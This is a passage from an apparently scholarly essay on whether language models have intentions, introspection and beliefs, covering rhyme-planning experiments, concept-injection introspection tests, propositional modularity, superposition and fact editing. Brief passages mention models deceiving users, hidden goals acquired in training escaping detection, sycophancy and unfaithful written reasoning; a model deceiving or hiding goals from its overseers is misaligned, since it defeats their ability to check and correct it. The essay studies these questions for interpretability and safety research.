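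The verdict on directive function is more generous. A state's "function" can mean what selection favoured it for, or what it contributes to a larger capacity. In the second sense, a prediction of "rabbit" that helps a model write good couplets has a function. But that doesn't make the prediction directive, because the detective's list can be useful without being directive. Williams needs the state to have the function of making the line end in "rabbit". The rhyming experiments show that it has this effect, but don't quite show that this is its function.

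Williams has doubts about commitment because a model keeps alternatives active. In the example Friedman and Duede give, a model that has settled on "hat" as a rhyme often writes a line that would suit "cat" just as well, and the representation of "cat" helps shape that line. In his abstract on PhilPeople, Williams calls his overall result mixed. He says the representations resemble intentions in many "perhaps surprising" respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

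### Keeping a Plan B

Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives open, citing the philosopher Sarah Paul's work on Plan B reasoning. If someone who intends to take the 9 o'clock train buys a ticket that is also valid on the 10 o'clock, the possibility of missing the first train has affected how she carries out her plan to catch it. Friedman and Duede suggest that "cat" may be the model's Plan B, but they don't insist on this reading. They think the example mainly shows how little researchers can learn by examining such states in isolation.

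The reply shows that someone can commit to one option and still be influenced by another. But someone with a Plan B also has a Plan A, and it isn't clear that the model has a Plan A at the line break. The activations there depend only on the text so far, so they are identical every time the model runs on the same first line. Only the random choice of words makes one run end in "rabbit" and another in "habit". When both endings occur, the activations at the line break can't already contain the decision between them. They are more like a shortlist in which one word may be much more likely than the other.

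The model might still commit to an ending later in the line. Commitment makes a decision harder to reverse than it was to make, so researchers could measure how strongly they have to steer the model towards "habit" at each word. An increase along the line would not be enough to show commitment, because once the model has written "like a starving", those words already make "habit" a poor ending. Researchers would also have to show that the increase is larger than the words alone would explain.

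Agents that work on longer tasks may show commitment more clearly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model and a "harness", a program that runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing the results. An agent that writes down a plan for repairing a program, runs the tests and changes its approach after a failure is keeping track of whether its attempt worked. Bratman would count that in favour of its having an intention. But the plan may be in a text file that the harness feeds back to the model. In that case the intention, if there is one, belongs to the whole system, and researchers won't find all of it in the activations.

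### Calling an ambulance

Researchers can also test for intention without examining a model's internals. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues: roughly, a system intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, when a user reports having a heart attack, GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 gives different advice when the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, then by this definition it had intended to get the user to call one.

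The definition handles side effects well. An ambulance's siren may wake the neighbours, but GPT-4 would presumably still advise calling an ambulance if they were already awake, so under the definition it did not intend to wake them. This agrees with Bratman's view that people need not intend every effect they expect.

Ward's test requires much less than commitment, though. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the room is already warm, so by a rough version of the test it intends to warm the room. Dennett might accept that, but someone who follows Bratman would not, since a thermostat makes no decisions that it must then stick to. A developer who needs to know which outcomes drive a model's behaviour can use the test without settling that disagreement. A positive result doesn't show that the model will keep its aim when circumstances change, because the test doesn't measure that.

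The distinction matters for detecting lies. Williams and colleagues say it is an open question whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires, which ordinarily include an intention to deceive. Ward's test could show that a model would not have made a false statement if the user had already believed it. That would be good evidence that the model was trying to make the user believe it, and safety researchers may not need more than that.

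A model can also represent an intention that isn't its own. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines messages whose meaning goes beyond their literal content. Probes could detect what the sender was trying to achieve, but the models often didn't act on it by default. Steering along a direction closely related to the representation made them act on it. The sender's intent was readable several layers before it affected the output. So a probe labelled "intent to get help" may have found a representation of what the user wants, which the model may not be acting on.

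Researchers should be equally careful with emotion words. A model needs some representation of anger to answer a furious complaint well, so researchers who find a direction for anger still have to determine whose anger it represents. Even if steering along it makes the model's own replies hostile, this shows that the direction affects how the model writes, not that the model feels angry, since an actor can also use an understanding of anger to speak an angry line.

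### Reporting a state without inferring it

A person who is aware of her thoughts can usually report them without watching her own behaviour. A language model's reports about itself may only imitate the way people describe their thoughts.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear failure of introspection when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model produced the standard school explanation of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The computation showed no sign of this method.

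*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also by Lindsey, describes experiments that don't rely on conversation alone. The researchers find the activations that represent a known concept, add them to the model's activations while it is doing something else, and see how this affects the model's reports about its internal state. Because they know which concept they added, they can check the reports. This kind of intervention could distinguish Sellars's Dick, who responds to his own thoughts, from someone who works out what he himself is probably thinking.

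*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models sometimes detected that a concept had been added to their internal activations and named it correctly. They also had some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they had read. These results apply to particular models under particular conditions, and the paper claims only a limited, functional form of awareness.

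Researchers need several controls to interpret such a result, including a measure of false alarms. Suppose a model reports an added concept in 30 of 100 trials with one and in 25 of 100 without. Its 30 correct reports are then hardly better than guesses. If it gives no false alarms, the same 30 reports are strong evidence that it detects something. A strong intervention might also make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to everything, so researchers should ask it unrelated questions to which the right answer is "no".

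An experiment that treats naming a concept as evidence of introspection needs to control for the concept's direct effect on the model's output. Turning up the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude talk about the bridge, and nobody would call that introspection. The same effect could put the word "bridge" into a sentence about thoughts, such as "I notice a thought about a bridge." It is stronger evidence of introspection if the model says it notices something unusual before it mentions bridges, since the direction for bridges has no obvious tendency to produce that remark.

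### A smoke alarm for activations

Lederman and Mahowald argued in 2026 that the concept-injection experiments show that models detect some intervention, but don't show that they have access to its content. On this view, a model might detect that its activations are abnormal and then guess which concept was injected.

A model that tends to say "apple" whenever it has to name a thought will guess correctly when the researchers add *apple*. They should therefore compare how often it says "apple" when they have added *apple* with how often it says "apple" when they have added something else. They should also include abstract or unusual concepts that the model is unlikely to guess.

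If the smoke-alarm reading is correct, the models may still have a kind of self-knowledge, like that of people who realise they have forgotten something without knowing what it is. But the evidence would not support the stronger claim that a model can report what it is representing. A developer who hopes to ask a model whether it is pursuing a hidden goal needs the stronger claim, because an alarm that only indicates that something is unusual wouldn't reveal the goal. The alarm might not even go off, since a goal acquired in training could be normal for that model.

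These experiments also differ from ordinary introspection. They test whether a model notices a concept that researchers added, whereas people mostly introspect on thoughts that arise in the usual way. The addition example did involve a state that arose in the usual way, and the model's report of it was wrong. A model could therefore be good at noticing added concepts and poor at explaining its own reasoning. Researchers would have to test both abilities before saying without qualification that it is aware of its internal states.

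### From reportable states to a workspace

According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of consciousness, specialised mental processes work mostly in isolation, but a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. For example, someone who consciously sees a red light can report it, remember it, stop the car and warn a passenger. Researchers have begun to apply this idea to language models, including Gurnee and colleagues in a 2026 paper on representations that a model can put into words.

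Calling part of a model a "workspace" implies that the model can use its contents for different tasks, as well as report them. A representation of Texas in the workspace, for example, should be available for naming the state, working out its capital and translating its name, and changing it should affect all three. The workspace should contain only some of what the model computes, since otherwise "workspace" would be just another name for the network. The paths that estimated 36 plus 59 seem to be outside it, because they determined the answer but didn't appear in the model's explanation.

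A model that meets all these conditions shares information in a way that resembles the arrangement Baars described. To conclude that the model is conscious, someone would also have to show that this arrangement is sufficient for consciousness, whatever it is made of. Baars's theory is one of several, and Searle would deny that the arrangement is sufficient in any system that only runs a program. Measuring which tasks share a representation cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same measurements.

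### Whether the qualifications fit the conclusions

Researchers limit what these words imply in several ways, of which quotation marks are the least informative. Lindsey and colleagues put them around "thinking about" when a model's features for a disease are active although the prompt never names it, but they mostly write "planning" without them. The TIME article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* also puts Claude's "thinking" in quotation marks but not its planning. There is some reason for the difference, since the experiments test for planning but not for thinking in general. But readers can't tell from the quotation marks which part of the word's meaning the writer doesn't intend.

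Quotation marks may also disappear when the audience changes. Anthropic's account for general readers describes a shared space "where thinking can happen before being translated into specific languages". The evidence is that many of the same features are active when Claude completes equivalent sentences in English, French and Chinese, and that swapping them changes the answer in all three. This supports a claim about shared representations. The word "thinking" adds to that claim, and it appears here without the quotation marks that at least signalled caution in the technical paper.

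*Intention Collapse* (2026) calls a model's internal state before it produces its answer an "intention", while denying that models think as people do. That disclaimer can be true and still leave open whether the state is an intention. The paper predicts that probes will find facts in this state that are missing from the final answer. This result would show that the state contains more information than the output, but not that it involves commitment or even an aim, so "the state before the output" would describe it equally well. LaCroix and colleagues might call this use of "intention" glosslighting, although the disclaimer is sincere.

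Maar and colleagues do better because they define planning and then measure what they defined. Under that definition, their conclusion that all 23 models plan follows from the results. They are less careful when they call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" and suggest that it may have critical consequences for safety. Safety researchers worry about planning that involves pursuing an aim despite obstacles, and a model can choose "an" in anticipation of "elephant" without being able to do that.

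Calling a model's introspective awareness "functional" warns readers not to infer that the model has experiences, but it doesn't answer Lederman and Mahowald's objection. They dispute the functional claim itself, because a model that can detect only that something has changed doesn't have the function of reporting what it represents. It would be safer to say that a model "detects some changes to its activations" until it can identify concepts added to them that it would be unlikely to guess.

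## Whether single beliefs can be found inside a network

A researcher who edits a model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris assumes that the model holds this belief separately from its others, so that it can change while the others stay mostly the same. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks have no separate beliefs of this kind, and that if human memory works like those networks, people have never had beliefs.

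### Clouseau and the butler

People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which beliefs led someone to a conclusion. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on either belief or both. People also assume that someone can lose a single belief. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

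Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for three assumptions about beliefs. The first is that beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that people can gain or lose them one at a time. The second is that beliefs have meanings, and the third is that a belief can help cause a conclusion or an action on one occasion and play no part on another. Many older theories of memory fit this picture. In a "semantic network", for example, every remembered proposition has its own node, and deleting the node removes only that memory.

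Their own example, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its input is a 16-digit code for a sentence. The first eight digits stand for an animal and the last eight for something it might have. They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right output for two sentences not in its training data, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

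A network of this size has 68 weights and five biases (constants added to a unit's input), and many of them contribute to every answer. The weights that help produce answers about dogs also help produce answers about fish, so nobody can point to the ones that store "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether this information played a part in a particular answer.

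They then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". A semantic network would have needed only an extra node. Network B differed from Network A in many places, and no one could pick out any of the differences as the information about eggs. Both networks store the fact that dogs have fur, but they share no feature of their units and weights that would let a scientist group them together as networks that store this fact.

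Ramsey and colleagues argued that if networks like these turn out to be the best theory of human memory, then beliefs will turn out not to exist, just like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They took no view on whether human memory works this way. Their argument excluded networks whose individual units stand for particular things and networks that merely implement a more conventional memory.

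Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) argues that our commonsense conception of the mind is a radically false theory, which a completed neuroscience will replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* entry traces this idea partly to Sellars. If the concept of a thought came from a theory, as Sellars suggested, that theory could be wrong, although Sellars himself thought it was right. Churchland rejected belief but still accepted representation, since he regarded a network's activations as positions on a map. An interpretability researcher could therefore agree with him about belief and still use probes to study representations.

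### Whether a belief needs a place of its own

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to one step in the argument. From the premise that no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of that proposition does no causal work. But something can have effects without having a separate part to itself. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even if the chemicals that make it up have no distinct role in biochemistry. (Her example has not aged well, because biochemists can trace the disease to a change in a single letter of DNA, but her point doesn't depend on it.)

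On Egan's view, people ordinarily think of beliefs as internal causes of behaviour, without assuming anything about how they are structured. Children can ascribe beliefs competently by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any view on whether a belief occupies one place in the head or many. Egan still requires more than the right behaviour. A robot that Martians operate by remote control might act exactly like a person, but it would have no beliefs of its own because its own internal states wouldn't cause its behaviour.

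She also corrects the story about forgetting by pointing out that nobody loses exactly one belief, since someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something.

Egan is right that a belief need not have a neat internal structure. But if Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are spread over the same connections, something must still make it true that he relied on one and not the other. The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test: a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for an ambulance would not have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would still have phoned without believing that cats have fur.

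In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Stich replied that Clark's test fails when a second belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train would then not count as a cause, although it was one.

In the same paper Stich lost confidence in the last step of the argument he had made with Ramsey and Garon, which concludes that there are no beliefs because common sense is badly wrong about them. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, which still existed. Stich came to think that when a theory is wrong enough, our ordinary understanding of what words refer to doesn't settle whether its terms refer to anything. "There are no beliefs" might then be neither true nor false. If he is right,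 researchers could learn everything about how a model stores facts and still have to decide whether to call what they found beliefs.

### Separate features in shared neurons

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that the discovery of a hidden discrete code in a network like theirs would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that such a discovery was likely. Critics can now draw on research on superposition, the hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have neurons.

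Two neurons can hold one feature along the direction (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons take part in both features, so neither neuron stands for anything by itself, yet a researcher can remove either feature without disturbing the other. A third feature makes this harder. Suppose the three directions are

$$a = (1,\,0), \quad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

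If only *a* is active, with strength 1, the readings along *b* and *c* are both −0.5. A later layer that sets negative values to zero will respond only to *a*. If *a* and *b* are both active, they interfere, and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The features are still separable, though less cleanly. Information can therefore be distributed across shared units and still be separable, whereas the 1990 argument treats distributed information as inseparable.

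Ramsey and colleagues considered whether beliefs could be patterns of activation. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. They denied that this point could be the belief, because it exists only while the network is processing the sentence. People keep their beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them. Most people, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials but have hardly ever thought about it.

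Their objection applies equally to the features that sparse autoencoders find. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has a fairly clear meaning, researchers can turn it up by itself, and it is active in some conversations and not in others. That is much of what people ordinarily expect of a belief. But the feature is active only for a moment at a time, and it stands for a bridge, which cannot be true or false. Chalmers notes possible exceptions, such as a unit that may encode the proposition that some code is unsafe, but he rules out a separate unit for every proposition.

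The list of features also depends on the autoencoder. Just over half of the 32 London boroughs seemed to have their own units, and Chalmers suggests that a larger autoencoder might find more. Suppose a small autoencoder has one unit for London and a larger one has separate units for Camden and Hackney. The model has not acquired new concepts, because only the researchers' tool has changed. This is called feature splitting, and it counts against the idea that a network contains a definite number of discrete items. It is a weaker objection to propositional modularity, because common sense doesn't supply a definite number of beliefs either, and nobody can say whether Henry has one belief about his keys or several.

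Interventions can also improve on Clark's test. Suppose that a model is given the evidence against the butler and outputs that he is lying. If researchers suppress whatever represents the train being out of service, the model might use the information about the hotel instead and give the same answer. They can prevent this by holding the hotel's contribution at the value it had in the original run. If the model then stops giving that answer, the original answer depended on the information about the train. So the question about Clouseau can have a clear meaning even for a network that stores everything in shared neurons, but this requires a component that represents the train as out of service, not just a feature for trains.

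### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

A belief that lasts for years would have to be stored in a network's weights. Meng and colleagues found the middle layer that mattered most for recalling where the Eiffel Tower is, and researchers could then alter that layer to make the model answer "Rome". Chalmers reports that an edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. That looks like changing one belief, since anyone who came to think the tower was in Rome would give the same advice.

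The resemblance fails in other cases. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "The Eiffel Tower". The method also seems more sensitive to words than to concepts, since it treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. The edit appears to change something narrower than a belief, perhaps a link from a name to a city but not from the city to the name.

Edits can spread too far as well as not far enough. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reported in 2023 that popular editing methods had large unwanted side effects that the usual tests missed. Some spreading is desirable, because a person who changes her mind about the tower should also change her travel plans. But if the edit alters answers logically unconnected to the tower, the researchers have not found a separate item.

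In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false claims carried over to practical tasks much better after training on documents than after editing. Training on documents doesn't target any particular fact's location, and in this respect it resembles the retraining that produced Network B. The method that came closest to giving a model a new belief was therefore the one least like adding a discrete item, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to find single beliefs inside a network.

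Modern findings therefore restore a good deal of discreteness for concepts that are active at a given moment, but much less for facts that a model retains. The 1990 conclusion still doesn't follow, because a model can gain a new belief without gaining a new part, as Egan would point out.

### When better understanding leaves fewer separate facts

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. For example, a single feature may respond to both the name of a bridge and photographs of it. State-of-the-world understanding connects features to match the facts and keeps up as those facts change, as Othello-GPT does when it tracks the board during a game. Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised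 facts with a compact mechanism that produces them.

Propositional modularity is hard to reconcile with principled understanding. A network that adds hours on a 12-hour clock must answer 144 different sums. If it has memorised them separately, a researcher might be able to delete "10 + 4 = 2" without affecting the other 143. If it places the hours on a circle and adds them there, it has no separate item for that sum to delete. By the 1990 standard, the network that memorised the sums would be a better candidate for having beliefs about them than the network that learned a general method of addition.

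Most people have never considered whether 3,417 plus 1 is 3,418, but we would say that they know it. Egan observes that this is a difficulty for the conventional theories too, because no memory has room for a separate entry for everything a person believes. Their defenders say that only some beliefs have entries, and that the rest are dispositions to work things out. A network that can work out sums should not count as lacking beliefs about them merely because it has no list of the answers.

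Beckmann and Queloz nevertheless think that these models understand things in a way radically different from ours, because the models have parallel mechanisms. A model may use several mechanisms at once for the same task, and some may be general while others are narrow rules of thumb. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two paths, neither of which contained the answer by itself.

People also combine estimates with rules of thumb, so parallel mechanisms alone don't make a mind strange. But they do make it riskier to ascribe a single belief to a model based on one answer. A small change in the question could shift the balance towards a different mechanism, and the model might then give an answer that contradicts the supposed belief.

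### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions. He contrasts this with conceptual interpretability, which only identifies the concepts a system uses. He says propositional interpretability requires neither a language of thought nor an architecture in which beliefs are basic parts. It could therefore succeed in a network that failed the 1990 test.

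Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought logging" system, which would list a model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The log should distinguish occurrent attitudes, such as the judgment about the queen, from dispositional ones, which the program has all the time. It couldn't list every dispositional attitude, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only current attitudes, or only the most important ones. A more ambitious version would also record which attitudes led to which others, which would settle the question about Clouseau.

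In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody will ever have all those facts about a person, but researchers who have a model's weights and activations have nearly all the facts about its computation, so they can try to answer Lewis's question about the model in practice.

Chalmers finds none of the current methods adequate. An ordinary probe tests for one proposition that researchers chose in advance, and they need to know when that proposition is true to train the probe. Feng and colleagues have partly overcome the first limitation. When a text says where several people live, one of their probes picks out the names and another picks out the countries. A third matches each name with its country, so the result is "Greg lives in Italy" rather than a list containing *Greg* and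 *Italy*. The method works for a few kinds of sentence and, like other probing methods, doesn't obviously extend to goals.

Sparse autoencoders suit an open-ended log better, but their units mostly stand for concepts, and a unit's label can mislead. For example, one unit is active when the model is being sycophantic. People can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so this unit may mark what the model is doing rather than what it represents.

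Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, in complete sentences that can include goals and probabilities. This reasoning would make an excellent log if it were reliable, but Chalmers cites evidence that it is often wrong about why a model gave its answer, and it probably leaves a lot out. For a model that doesn't reason this way, asking for written steps would reveal even less, because the steps would play no part in producing its answers.

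The version of this programme that Chalmers recommends to researchers who want to avoid philosophical disputes assumes that models have attitudes and doesn't test whether they do. His generalized attitudes require so little that a thermostat has some, so a log of almost any system will have entries. Researchers could find that some entries are wrong, but not that the system had no attitudes to log. Chalmers also describes a "mentalistic" version, which would use the same methods to help decide whether a system has genuine beliefs and desires.

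Researchers need a result that could count against attributing attitudes to a program at all. Chalmers holds that beliefs and desires, by their nature, combine to produce action, which suggests an experiment. Researchers could reverse the chess program's judgment that moving the queen will win. The program should then avoid the move if its goal is to win, and become more likely to make it if they have given it the goal of losing. If the state pushed the program towards or away from the move regardless of the goal, it would not be working as a belief, even if the log listed it as one. Repeated failures of this kind would be a reason to think that attitudes were the wrong way to describe that program.

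### Contents that no sentence expresses

A thought log has to be written in some language. Chalmers allows that it may need new notation for propositions our sentences can't express. Cappelen and Dever, who are confident that ChatGPT has ordinary beliefs, speculate in *Going Whole Hog* that AI systems may also have "alien" contents, which lie outside human conceptual schemes. Arai and Tsugawa see a more general mismatch between Brandom's theory, which starts from discrete propositions, and models that process continuous vectors.

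Continuous vectors alone are weak evidence of alien content, since the pitch of a voice also varies continuously and people use their voices to say definite things. The units in Claude 3 Sonnet that nobody could interpret are better candidates for alien content, because they made up more than half of all the units. But an uninterpretable unit could also be noise, a flaw in the autoencoder, or a fragment of an ordinary concept that the autoencoder split badly.

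To argue that such a unit has alien content, researchers would have to show that it responds to inputs and affects outputs systematically. For example, it might respond to a set of texts that no human word describes, and have the same kind of effect on the output each time. If people could learn to predict which new texts would activate the unit, they would have begun to learn the concept, and it would be less alien than it first seemed. If only another model could predict this, researchers would have good evidence that the unit had content, but they couldn't say what that content was.

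### If no existing word fits

Suppose researchers edit a model to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Its answers then state that the tower is in Rome and recommend flights there, but they don't mention the tower when a user asks what there is to see in Rome. It doesn't seem right to say either that the model believes the tower is in Rome or that it doesn't.

One option is to keep "believes" and let it come in degrees. Chalmers mentions "in-between believing", an idea Eric Schwitzgebel meant for people who lack a definite belief either way. This needs no new vocabulary, and it fits a model whose answers depend on the wording of the question. But a developer can't tell from "it half believes it" when the model will behave like a believer, so researchers who use the word this way should specify which tasks the model handled as a believer would.

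In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that when he says language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" does not always fit what a model says, even where it would fit if a person said the same thing. This claim is more modest than many readers took it to be, and it leaves researchers to judge for each use of the word whether it misleads.

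Another option is to redefine "belief", as Chalmers does with generalized attitudes. Schwitzgebel has suggested writing "belief\*" for a version that sets aside questions about consciousness. The asterisk reminds readers that the word has a changed meaning, which a definition in the methods section may fail to do, but it is easily lost when someone reads the sentence aloud or a journalist summarises it.

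Researchers could also coin a new term. The edited model might have a "one-way fact", meaning a stored link that takes it from the tower to Rome but not from Rome to the tower. Unlike "belief", this term doesn't lead anyone to expect the model to mention the tower when it describes Rome. But it gives no basis for any expectations until someone finds out what else one-way facts do. Ramsey and colleagues doubted that networks storing the same information had anything in common that a science could use. If researchers find one-way facts in many models and can use them to predict which questions a model will get wrong, the new term will be scientifically useful in a way that "belief" has not yet been shown to be for these systems.
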